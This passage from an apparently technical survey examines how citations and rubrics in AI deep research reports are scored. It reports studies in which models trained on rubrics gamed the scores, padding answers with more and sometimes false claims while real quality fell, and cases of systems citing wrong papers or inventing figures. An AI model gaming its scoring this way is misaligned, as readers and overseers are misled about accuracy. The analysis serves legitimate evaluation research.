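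Length sways LLM judges in some other settings, but it's less clear that they favor long research reports. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken conversations, measured a length bias of 17.3 percent in LLM judges and 12.9 percent in people. *MMReview* (2025) found that language models reviewing scientific papers gave higher scores to longer ones, which did not match human reviewers' judgments. But *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, found almost no correlation between length and quality scores across 800 reports. It also found little association within most of its 50 tasks.

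Liu, Zhong and colleagues attributed only 7.7 percent of their misjudged cases to length or formatting. But they compared only reports of similar length (within 10 percent), so their test could hardly detect a preference for length. They did find that dense tables and precise numbers impressed the judges, who sometimes failed to check whether the data was correct or had a source.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading, create a clearer incentive. ResearcherBench, a benchmark of questions about AI research, calculates a coverage score:

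$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the report covers the item and 0 if not. In one example, the items have weights of 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. A report that leaves out the third item scores 0.75. Adding a passage on that item would raise the score to 1, and the formula has no term for whether the passage is accurate.

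Most rubrics seem to reward answers mainly for what they include. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria for medical and scientific questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify correctness or that penalize unwanted content carried 8.6 percent.

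They then trained a small language model on such rubrics. In the medical run with the more accurate grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the cause correlational because they didn't train a model on a rubric with different proportions.

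*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause. The researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how a typical rubric score changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model trained on this score wrote answers four times as long. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

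Cutting the answers by 42 percent did not change the physicians' score, so length alone did not cause the loss. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only if a whole group was met, they recovered a third of the loss. Adding up separate points for each item therefore explains part of it.

Both experiments used medical or scientific answers, not research reports with citations. If the same incentive applies to reports, a system would gain by writing something on every item a rubric might contain, even when its search had found nothing on that item.

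### Whether readers want more than the sources contain

People want more from a research report than summaries. According to King, Miroyan and Wu, users asked for a simple fact in only about one in five questions on Search Arena. In many of the others, they asked for comparisons, recommendations or explanations, and a system that never went beyond its sources would often be useless for these.

A report can draw conclusions that go beyond its sources, as long as it marks them as the writer's own. The estimate of the metro market could be useful if the report added one sentence: "This estimate assumes that metro trains wear out their strips as fast as high-speed trains do." The reader could then accept the assumption, reject it or look for a better figure.

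A useful label has to state the assumption, as the sentence about metro trains does, because vague caution can mislead readers. In Zyskind's test on new papers, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied but stated this plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. This hedging made new work seem less new. When Zyskind had other AI models read the answers as a researcher might, they advised explaining what was new about the project after 84 percent of the answers that didn't plainly call the question open, compared with 23 percent of those that did.

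An invented fact is unsupported however it is labeled. A reader can examine the premises of an inference, but Duan's 30.2 percent return apparently has none. Calling it "the writer's estimate" would mislead readers into thinking that someone had calculated it.

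## Checking statements that carry a citation

Most audits of deep research systems start with cited statements because the checker knows where to look for the evidence. The checker splits the report into statements, matches citations to statements, opens each cited page, finds the relevant passage and judges whether it supports the statement. Researchers have automated all five steps. Each step involves a choice, and some of these choices can change a system's score by ten points or more.

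### ReportBench and its match rates

To build ReportBench, Li and colleagues collected 678 peer-reviewed literature surveys and had a language model write requests for which each survey would be the ideal answer. Each request is a sentence, a paragraph or a detailed brief, and sets a cutoff date to keep systems from using work newer than the survey. Some models ignored the date and looked up the survey itself, so the researchers also forbade systems to cite it. The final benchmark has 100 requests, each from a different survey.

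In July 2025, the researchers collected reports from OpenAI's and Google's deep research systems. They also gave four general models a search tool and a page reader, with at most five tool calls per request. GPT-4o then checked the cited statements.

| System | Cited statements per report | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.87% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.94% |
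| Claude 4 Sonnet with search tools | 14.9 | 73.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools | 6.6 | 59.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 12.1 | 44.88% |
| o3 with search tools | 16.2 | 31.43% |

The paper's discussion of these results mistakenly reports a "high average alignment score (88.2)" for OpenAI's system. The 88.2 is the number of cited statements per report, and the figure for agreement with sources is 78.87 percent.

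OpenAI's deep research system ran on o3, so the base model can't explain the difference between its 78.87 percent and o3's 31.43 percent. Li and colleagues suspect extra training or a separate writing stage. The limit of five tool calls may have hurt o3, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached almost 74 percent under the same limit. Some of o3's mismatches may also be dead or invented links, because ReportBench counts a citation as a mismatch if its page can't be opened.

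### Splitting the report

Li and colleagues tell GPT-4o to extract single-sentence claims and to repeat a claim for every web address it cites. They therefore count pairs of a statement and a source, as Du and colleagues do. By this count, the Norbridge report's match rate is three out of five, or 60 percent, instead of two out of three.

The score also depends on how much text counts as one statement. Suppose the Norbridge report had merged S1 and S3 into one sentence: "The library began opening on Sundays in March 2023, and 72 percent of users want this to continue." A strict judge would fail the whole sentence because no source contains the 72 percent figure. If the checker split the sentence in two, one half would pass and the score would rise from 0 to 50 percent. A lenient judge might pass the whole sentence because its first half is supported, and splitting it would then lower the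 score from 100 to 50 percent.

*DEER* splits sentences into their smallest checkable claims and replaces pronouns with the names they stand for. Human annotators who did this for two reports found 728 claims, about 7.2 per paragraph. GPT-5-mini, the inexpensive model the benchmark uses for this step, found about 5.2 per paragraph but covered 91 percent of the annotators' claims, so it probably combined some of them.

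### Deciding which citation covers which statement

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. Among the claims that *DEER* treats as checkable against the report's sources, only 62.5 percent had their own citation marker. The others relied on a citation elsewhere in the report, so a checker that covers only sentences with markers would miss them.

One solution is a fixed rule. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. Consider what this would do to a paragraph made of three of the Norbridge statements:

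> The library building was once a corn exchange. No other library in the county opens on Sundays. The library began opening on Sundays in March 2023 [A].

ReportBench's instructions would yield one cited statement, which matches its source, so the paragraph scores 100 percent. The closing-citation rule requires source A to support all three sentences, but it supports only one, so the score is 33 percent. Either reading is defensible because the text doesn't show which sentences the writer meant the citation to cover.

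*DEER*, from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, uses a language model to make this decision sentence by sentence. The model sorts every claim into one of six types. Some of the examples below come from the earlier table, and the rest are additions to the Norbridge report.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The claim has its own citation | S1 |
| B | The citation is in an earlier sentence of the same section | "The new hours began in the spring," just after S1 |
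| C | The citation is in an earlier section | "By March 2024, Sunday opening was a year old," in the conclusion |
| D | The claim restates the report's own content | "This report has reviewed Sunday opening." |
| E | The claim needs no citation | S4 |
| F | The claim needs a source, but the report gives none | S5 and S6 |

Types A, B and C go on to the next step. For B and C, the model names the earlier sentences on which the claim depends, and the claim inherits their citations. If $C(s_i)$ is the set of citations attached to sentence $s_i$, and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the checker compares $s_i$ with the sources in

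$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

An inherited citation is only a candidate, because the checker still has to read the source. A wrong link can't by itself turn an unsupported claim into a supported one, but it can change the score. In the paragraph above, the claims about the corn exchange and other libraries are both type F, so they are excluded and the score is one out of one. If the model mistakenly marked the corn exchange sentence as dependent on S1, the claim would become type B. It would then fail the check, because source A doesn't support it, and the score would fall to one out of two.

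*DEER* reports that inherited citations raise the checkable share of claims from 62.5 to about 91 percent, but the method for tracing them is less precise than this suggests. In a test on 131 implicit claims that the model had already sorted correctly, the method recovered 74 percent of the right citations, and 71 percent of the citations it returned were right. A much cruder method, which collects every citation within a small window around the claim, recovered 80 percent with a precision of 68 percent. Widening the window raised recovery to 93 percent but lowered precision to 56 percent.

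GPT-5-mini also makes errors when sorting claims. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 68 for sorting claims into the six types and 79 for the simpler task of separating checkable claims from uncheckable ones. The 91 percent estimate appears to exclude these sorting errors.

### Opening the page

A cited page may be behind a paywall, block automated visitors or fail to load on the day of the check. Li and colleagues count these citations as mismatches, while *Does the Citation Matter?* sets them aside as indeterminate.

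The human check in *DEER* shows how much this choice can matter. Two reviewers compared 100 claims with their sources and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. Their only other label was "error", for pages they couldn't read, which presumably accounts for the remaining 13. If unreadable pages count as failures, 82 percent of the claims have support. If they are left out, the figure is 82 of 87, or 94 percent. An audit can avoid choosing by reporting a range. With $s$ supported claims, $u$ unsupported and $m$ unreadable, the true share lies between

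$$\frac{s}{s+u+m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+m}{s+u+m}$$

which here means between 82 and 95 percent.

A temporary database error can also make a real reference look fabricated. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations that three AI models had attached to answers about biomedical research. At first, when a database rejected a request because it had received too many, the checking program recorded the reference as nonexistent. This inflated the number of fabrications more than tenfold. After Jeong separated failed requests from missing records and retried the failures, only about 35 citations (0.7 percent) had no matching record.

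The opposite mistake is to accept a page just because the server responded. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a link passes if the server returns status code 200, the standard signal for success. Some sites also return this code with a login form or a notice that the article has been removed.

### Finding the passage

Many sources are too long to compare in full with every statement, so checkers first look for the relevant part. In ReportBench, GPT-4o reads the page and returns any content that supports the statement, or "NOT_FOUND". A second prompt then compares the statement with only the returned text.

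The judge therefore depends on what GPT-4o selected in response to the first prompt. Suppose a survey report says on one page that 72 percent of users want Sunday opening to continue, and on another that only 50 regular visitors replied. Because the first prompt is a request for supporting content, GPT-4o might return the 72 percent figure without the qualification. The prompt also includes no instruction to return passages that contradict the statement.

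Selecting passages by similarity saves money but somewhat reduces accuracy. *DEER* divides each source into chunks of about 1,000 tokens and gives the judge the two that most resemble the claim. Compared with using the whole source, this cut the cost per 1,000 claims from $3.46 to $0.95 but lowered the judge's F1 from 91.6 to 87.3. Using four chunks instead of two raised accuracy from 77.0 to 79.3 percent.

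Onweller and colleagues judged a page's relevance from its first 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words). They give no such limit for the separate fact check, but their outline of the program passes the same page content to both, so it is unclear whether the fact check covered whole pages. A statement fails if its facts are absent from the text given to the judge. If that text was only the opening of a long document, a correct figure from page 12 would count as an error.

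Jeong's judges read even less, just the title and abstract of each cited paper. This seems to have caused few false rejections, even though many findings appear only in the body of a paper. When a judge read the full text of 149 cited papers, it rejected 16.1 percent, about the same share as in the main audit.

### Judging support

The simplest judge answers yes or no, so it must count partial support as one or the other. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, instead score each pair of a claim and a source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They tested four commercial systems on 100 requests and published the average score and the share of pairs with full support. The average equals the share with full support minus the share with none, so readers can calculate the shares with no support and partial support from the published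 figures.

| System | Full support | Partial support (calculated) | No support (calculated) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 0.49 |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 0.42 |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 0.46 |

A ranking of systems by citation quality means little unless it states how it counts partial support. OpenAI's system comes first if only full support counts, and Qwen's comes first on the average score. If partial support also counts, Gemini's system comes first with 91 percent and OpenAI's comes last with 78 percent.

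### Working links, relevant pages and supported facts

Onweller and colleagues report three results for each citation, from the easiest test to the hardest:

1. *Link works*: the program can open the page.
2. *Relevant content*: a language model finds that the page is about the same topic as the statement.
3. *Fact check*: a language model finds that the page supports the statement's facts, numbers and dates.

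They built a research agent with web search, ran it with 14 different models and checked the citations in its reports. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
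| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent of citations passed the fact check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it.

The name "fact check" is misleading, however, because the test measures whether the cited page supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. A citation fails if the page contradicts the statement, if the page doesn't mention the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that about half of its statements were false.

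The procedure may also partly explain the low scores. Under the closing-citation rule, one source must support several sentences, and the judge may have seen only part of each page. Du and colleagues found citation accuracy of 78 to 90 percent for four commercial systems on DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of the queries for this test. Those systems were different from the ones tested here, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the method.

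The size of the test is also uncertain. The paper reports 130 queries, but several of its success rates (the share of queries that produced a report with valid citations) are impossible with that number. For example, the paper gives 83.3 percent for one model, but 108 successes out of 130 would be 83.1 percent and 109 would be 83.8. All the published rates are possible with 30 queries, so some results may be based on fewer reports than the description implies.

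### Real papers that are the wrong papers

*OpenBioRQ* examines citations that pass the first test but fail the last. Jeong gave three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, access to ten biomedical databases and asked them unsettled research questions. Because these questions have no agreed answer to reproduce, a model has to find its own evidence.

In one answer, a model wrote that an mRNA vaccine was still about 91 percent effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A program that only tested whether the identifier existed would have accepted the citation.

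Jeong's main judge, GLM-5.1, compared 4,649 real citations with the claims they accompanied:

| Model | Citations | Full support | Partial support | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

"Wrong paper" means any real paper that gives the claim no support, even one on the right topic. The overall rate depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4, which supplied most of the citations. The unweighted average of the three models' rates is about 30 percent, but GLM-5.1's rate, which comes from a small sample, pulls it up.

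The large middle column, partial support, is a bigger source of uncertainty. The match rate is 37 percent if only full support counts and 84 percent if partial support counts too. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the wrong-paper rate at 10.6 percent and rated fewer citations as partial (about 28 percent), which leaves roughly 60 percent with full support. The two judges disagreed more about what counts as full support than about which papers were wrong.

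A fault in the splitting step also distorted the first results. About 11 percent of the extracted snippets contained only a fragment of a reference, with no claim to check, and the judge tended to mark these as unsupported. After Jeong extracted the missing claims, only about a fifth of these citations turned out to be wrong. If the judge had rejected all of them at first, the fault would have added about nine percentage points to the wrong-paper rate.

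### Citation recall

Most scores in this section check a statement against each of its sources separately, but citation recall checks it against all of them together. The difference matters when the evidence is spread over several sources. Suppose the Norbridge report says that Sundays are busier than Saturdays and cites one source for Sunday attendance and another for Saturday attendance. Neither source alone supports the comparison, so a strict check of each source would record two failures. The two sources together support it, so the statement counts toward recall.

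The result also depends on which statements are included. Recall for the original Norbridge report is 2/6 over all its statements but 2/3 over only the cited ones.

*DEER* reports two figures that connect these results. Its "claim factuality" is the share of type A, B and C claims that their sources support, which is 2/3 for the Norbridge report. Its "evidence coverage" is the share of all claims that belong to those three types, or 3/6. Multiplying them gives recall over all the statements:

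$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{6} = \frac{2}{6}$$

Taken alone, the first figure would look good even for a report that was mostly uncited. Like the fact check in the three-part test, "claim factuality" measures whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true.

### How often the judge is wrong

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by having people check some of the same statements. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with the judge 69 percent of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75 percent on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researchers had not. Much of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret. Without that system, agreement rose to 75 percent on full support and 81 percent on citations.

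Other judges make the opposite error and reject supported claims. *DEER* tested its judge on the 87 claims for which human reviewers had reached a verdict. The judge was right on 77 percent of them, but a judge that approved every claim would have been right on 94 percent, because only five were unsupported. Most of the roughly 20 mistakes must therefore have been rejections of supported claims.

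Agreement also depends on which person checks the claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three LLM judges with two human annotators, who labeled mostly different claims. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95 percent of claims and with the other on 80 to 90 percent. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly.

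The direction of a judge's errors can matter as much as their number. Suppose 90 percent of a report's claims are supported. A strict judge that accepts 80 percent of the supported claims and 10 percent of the unsupported ones will score the report at 73 percent. A lenient judge that accepts 98 percent of the supported claims and half of the unsupported ones will score it at 93 percent.

Agreement can be high when the categories are clear. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal reports, separately checks whether a law or case exists, whether the report represents it faithfully and whether it applies to the matter. Its judge and a legal expert reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

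Relevance seems harder to judge than factual support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* used a council of six LLM judges to produce reference labels for 624 pairs of claims and sources. The judges were not unanimous on relevance for 263 pairs, compared with 115 for factual support. One of the paper's examples may help explain why. A claim says that the Taylor series in calculus is a finite sum, but the textbook it cites defines the series as an infinite sum. The citation fails the relevance test because the book contradicts the claim, even though the book is clearly about the right subject.

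Agreement among language models can also hide shared errors. Jeong's two judges, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, had a kappa of 0.755 with each other. Jeong, who is not a medical expert, then labeled 50 citations without seeing their verdicts and reached a kappa of only 0.29 with GLM-5.1 and 0.51 with Claude. Jeong marked 6 of the 50 as wrong papers, while GLM-5.1 marked 18 and Claude marked 11. Only a specialist could determine whether the models were too strict or Jeong accepted papers that were on the right topic but didn't establish the claim.

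Tuning a judge to match people doesn't fully solve the problem. Fan and colleagues adjusted their judge's instructions until its scores for 120 reports were close to those of three experts, then measured agreement on the same 120 reports. The remaining difference in the average support score was 0.29 per report, while the best and worst systems in their comparison differed by only 0.13. Averaging over 100 reports reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias for or against one system's style. All 120 reports came from Qwen's system, so the test can't show whether the judge treats the other three systems the same way.

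A good test of a judge needs plenty of unsupported claims, and random samples may not contain enough. *DEER* created more by reversing the meaning of sound claims or changing their numbers, and its judge was right about 88.5 percent of the resulting set. But these errors are fairly easy to detect, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the judge handles claims that go slightly beyond what a source on the right topic supports.

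## Measuring redundant citations

A judge that compares each citation with its source can find incorrect citations but not unnecessary ones. To identify an unnecessary citation, a measure must test whether removing it would leave the statement with less support. The most widely used measure of citation quality tests something slightly different, and redundant citations pass it.

### Citation precision

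Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave citation precision its standard definition. Let $C$ be the set of sources cited for a statement $s$. Let $\phi(X, s)$ be 1 if the sources in $X$, read together, support $s$, and 0 if they don't. A citation $c$ passes if

$$\phi(C, s) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \big[\,\phi(\{c\}, s) = 1 \ \text{ or } \ \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 0\,\big]$$

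In words, the cited sources must support the statement together, and $c$ must either support it alone or be a part that the others can't replace. Citation precision is the share of citations that pass. The Norbridge report has five:

| Citation | Do the cited sources together support the statement? | Does this source support it alone? | Does support fail without this source? | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
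| A for S1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A for S2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B for S2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C for S2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| D for S3 | No | No | Yes | No |

Three of the five pass, so precision is 60 percent. The formula flags C, the national guide that never mentions Norbridge, but not B, the newspaper article, because a source that could support the statement alone passes even when another source already does.

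Adding redundant citations can therefore raise the score. If the report cited seven more articles that repeat the figure of 400 visitors, all seven would pass and precision would rise to 10 out of 12, or 83 percent. Gao and colleagues limited this in their benchmark by allowing at most three citations per statement.

They left the gap on purpose, arguing that human writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility and that readers may want several sources for a critical claim such as medical advice. The measure was meant to detect irrelevant citations, and a low score indicates a problem, but a high score doesn't show whether the citations are redundant.

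The formula does not penalize duplicate citations when each supports the whole statement, but it rejects both when each supports only the same part, even though the statement needs one of them. Suppose the report says that Sundays are busier than Saturdays, citing A and B for the Sunday figure and a new source, E, for the Saturday figure. Neither A nor B supports the comparison alone, and removing either one still leaves enough evidence for it, so both fail. Precision for this statement is one out of three. If the report had cited only A and E, both would have passed.

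Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula wrongly penalizes some partial support. They describe an alternative by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which accepts a partly supporting source if the citations together support the statement and no single one does so alone. A, B and E would all pass under this alternative. But B would still pass for S2, because the alternative accepts any source that fully supports its statement.

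The automatic check was also only moderately accurate. It agreed with human labels on 77.6 percent of citations, and human annotators accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant. The small language model that made the decisions couldn't detect partial support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) later redefined relevance for its own version of the measure.

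The original formula is still in use. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a system that writes illustrated technical reports. The paper first splits sentences into single claims, which avoids most cases of partial support, and reports a precision of 75 percent. However, all the claims in a paragraph appear to share that paragraph's citations, so a source that supports only the first of three claims could count as irrelevant to the other two, even if the writer placed it correctly.

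Redundant sources also pass some of the measures that developers use in training. The citation reward in *DeepRubric* depends on whether the cited snippets contain key information relevant to the claim, so a second source that repeats the same fact also qualifies. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) warns that duplicated sources can similarly inflate citation scores on DeepResearch Bench.

### Scoring the surplus directly

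A few measures treat redundancy as a separate fault. *CiteEval* (2025) has a judge edit a sentence's citations before rating them from 1 to 5. The judge can delete a citation because it misleads, because a better source exists, or because other citations already contain enough evidence. For S2, the judge would delete C as misleading and B as redundant. The judge can also add a citation that makes the statement more credible, which allows for cases where one source is too few.

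*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar distinction to train a search agent. A judge counts redundant and irrelevant citations separately, then grades the overall problem on a four-point scale. The grades are loosely defined, so the same report can fit two of them. The Norbridge report has two problem citations, B and C, and one or two is a minor fault under the prompt. But two out of five is 40 percent, which falls in the next, more serious grade.

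Some benchmarks unintentionally reward redundant citations. In MMDocRAG, a model answers a question about a document by citing some of 15 candidate quotes, which can be passages or images. The benchmark compares the model's choices with a list of correct quotes and calculates an F1 score. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined 200 of the questions and found that in 46 percent of the usable ones, the list included quotes that repeated each other. If a list consisted of two such quotes, A and B, a model that cited only A would have perfect precision but a recall of one half, for an F1 of 0.67, while a model that cited both would score 1.

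Yuan and colleagues corrected this by grouping quotes that establish the same fact. A model then gets credit for a quote it left out if the quotes it cited cover the same facts. Rescoring published answers this way reversed 11.4 percent of the pairwise rankings among the 65 stronger systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th place and GPT-4.1-mini from 10th to 21st; both cited about five quotes per question. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. The trained Qwen models cited at most two quotes per question on average.

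The second copy no longer raises the corrected score, but it doesn't lower it either. The score also depends on labels from a language model. Two human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed 13 of the 15 MMDocRAG questions that the model had marked as having such copies.

### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE*, the audit with one grid for citations and another for support, checks for redundancy across a whole report. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected answers to 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from August 27, 2025. The paper counts nine system configurations, but the ICLR 2026 conference version reports results for eleven.

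Five of the audit's eight measures concern sources and citations. The paper illustrates them with an answer with five sources and seven statements, six of which are relevant to the question. The last column applies the same rules to the Norbridge report, excluding S4 as filler.

| Measure | What it divides | Paper's example | Norbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited sources | Listed sources with no citation, by all listed sources | 0/5 | 0/4 |
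| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports, by all relevant statements | 1/6 | 3/5 |
| Source necessity | The fewest sources that cover every supported statement, by all listed sources | 3/5 | 1/4 |
| Citation accuracy | Correct citations, by all citations | 4/7 | 3/5 |
| Citation thoroughness | Correct citations, by all pairs in which a listed source supports a statement | 4/10 | 3/3 |

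Source necessity is the metric that addresses redundancy. Source A supports both S1 and S2, so the Norbridge report needs only one of its four sources. By comparison, three of its five citations pass the citation precision test.

Citation thoroughness, by contrast, rewards redundant citations. In the paper's example, the answer would need ten correct citations for a perfect score, even though three sources cover everything. If the Norbridge report kept B in its source list but stopped citing it for S2, thoroughness would fall from 3/3 to 2/3. The paper's scorecard softens this by accepting any thoroughness score of 50 percent or more. The design advice behind the audit contains the same tension, since the paper lists both "cite all relevant sources" and "present only necessary sources" under source necessity.

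Source necessity also doesn't depend on where the citations are. In the paper's example, source 3 is cited only once, for a statement it doesn't support. But it supports another statement, so it still counts as necessary. A report could therefore have a perfect necessity score even if every citation were in the wrong place.

### What the audit found

These are the ICLR results for the deep research products of four companies. ARI is a second research product from You.com.

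| | GPT-5 | You.com | You.com ARI | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sources | 18.3 | 57.2 | 198.6 | 7.7 | 33.2 |
| Statements | 141.6 | 52.7 | 39.1 | 30.1 | 23.9 |
| Citations per statement | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Uncited sources | 0.0% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 57.5% | 14.5% |
| Unsupported statements | 12.5% | 74.6% | 62.9% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| Source necessity | 87.5% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 5.5% | 33.1% |
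| Citation accuracy | 79.1% | 72.3% | 39.3% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5% | 83.5% | 96.8% | 9.1% | 27.1% |

GPT-5 did best on most of these measures. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues observed that it wrote short, well-defined statements and cited sources that directly supported them. Perplexity's system spread citations over loosely related pages and relied heavily on the first ones it found. ARI listed by far the most sources, yet the judge found no support for most of its relevant statements.

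The paper uses You.com's system as its example of over-citation, presumably because it listed 57 sources. But that system attached fewer citations to its statements than GPT-5 did. Multiplying the averages gives about 42 citations per report for You.com and nearly 200 for GPT-5. You.com stands out for its padded bibliography, since it never cited two-thirds of the sources it listed. Deleting the uncited entries would cut the list to about 19 without changing the report's text.

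Neither number of citations per statement shows whether the citations were redundant. GPT-5's average of 1.4 could mean that many statements had a useful second source or that a few had many duplicates.

### Problems with the figures

The paper's definition of source necessity mistakenly names *minimum vertex cover* instead of *set cover*. The audit needs the smallest group of sources that together cover every supported statement, which is a set cover problem. If a line joins each source to every statement it supports, minimum vertex cover finds the smallest group of points, which can be sources or statements, that touches every line.

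Set cover and vertex cover can give different answers. In the Norbridge report, the lines run from A to S1, from A to S2 and from B to S2. A alone solves the set cover problem because it reaches both statements. But a vertex cover made only of sources would also have to include B, because A doesn't touch the line from B to S2. In general, it would include every source that supports any statement, so this measure would find useless sources but not redundant ones. Citation precision has the same limitation.

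The paper's worked example follows set cover. It gives sources 1, 2 and 3 as a solution even though source 4 also supports the first statement. A vertex cover would have to include either source 4 or the first statement, to cover the link between them. The program may have computed something other than set cover, because the paper names the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which helps find vertex covers quickly but doesn't solve set cover, a much harder problem in general.

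The program also seems to have counted too many sources as necessary. The smallest set never needs more sources than there are statements to cover. ARI averaged 39 statements and 199 sources, so its necessity score should be about 20 percent at most, but the table gives 42.7 percent. The other You.com system averaged about 24 relevant statements, only about 6 of them supported, but its score of 63.2 percent implies 36 necessary sources. Averages can mislead when reports vary widely, but these gaps are large. Both scores would make sense if the program counted every source that supported at least one statement.

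Other figures are hard to reconcile too:

- Gemini averaged about 5 citations per report but supposedly cited 28 different sources. ARI averaged about 66 citations but supposedly cited all 199 of its sources. This is possible only if one citation can stand for many sources.
- For ARI and for GPT-5 in both its deep research and web search modes, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100 percent. Nothing in the definitions requires this, so one figure may have replaced the other by mistake.
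- Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3 percent in the table but 40.3 percent in the text. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had the same discrepancy in their 2025 preprint.

The support grid depends on an LLM judge. On 100 checks, the judge's answers had a correlation of 0.62 with human annotators' answers. If half of the judge's answers and half of the annotators' were "supported", they would have agreed on about 81 percent of the checks. Source necessity is especially sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge missed that A supports S2, B would become necessary and the Norbridge score would rise from 1/4 to 2/4.

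The broad contrasts are probably more reliable than the exact scores. For example, identifying the many sources that You.com lists but never cites doesn't require judging whether a source supports a claim. The necessity scores are much weaker evidence of how much redundancy each system produced.

### When a second source is useful

A source that adds no support in the narrow sense can still make a statement more credible. Suppose the library's annual report and the local newspaper each print a wrong attendance figure one time in ten. If the newspaper counted the visitors itself and its errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. If it copied the figure from the annual report, the second citation leaves the risk of error at one in ten. The support grid doesn't distinguish these cases, because both sources get a tick in each.

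Independent confirmation matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences, as in the medical advice that Gao and colleagues mention, and matters little for details such as the date a library changed its hours.

Some statements need several sources because of what they assert. "Several studies have found a benefit" needs more than one study, or a review that covers them. A statement that experts disagree may need a source for each position, because removing one would leave the disagreement without evidence. *A Tale of Two Graphs* rechecked 20 conclusions that combine several sources, this time checking each against all its citations together. It attributed most of its system's apparent shortfall in accuracy to the usual practice of checking citations one at a time.

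A report can also depend too much on one source. *Super Research* (2026), a benchmark for very broad questions, includes a diagnostic that penalizes a report for relying mainly on a single source throughout. Source necessity has no such penalty, so a report that summarized one long document and listed no other sources would score 100 percent if the document supported at least one statement.

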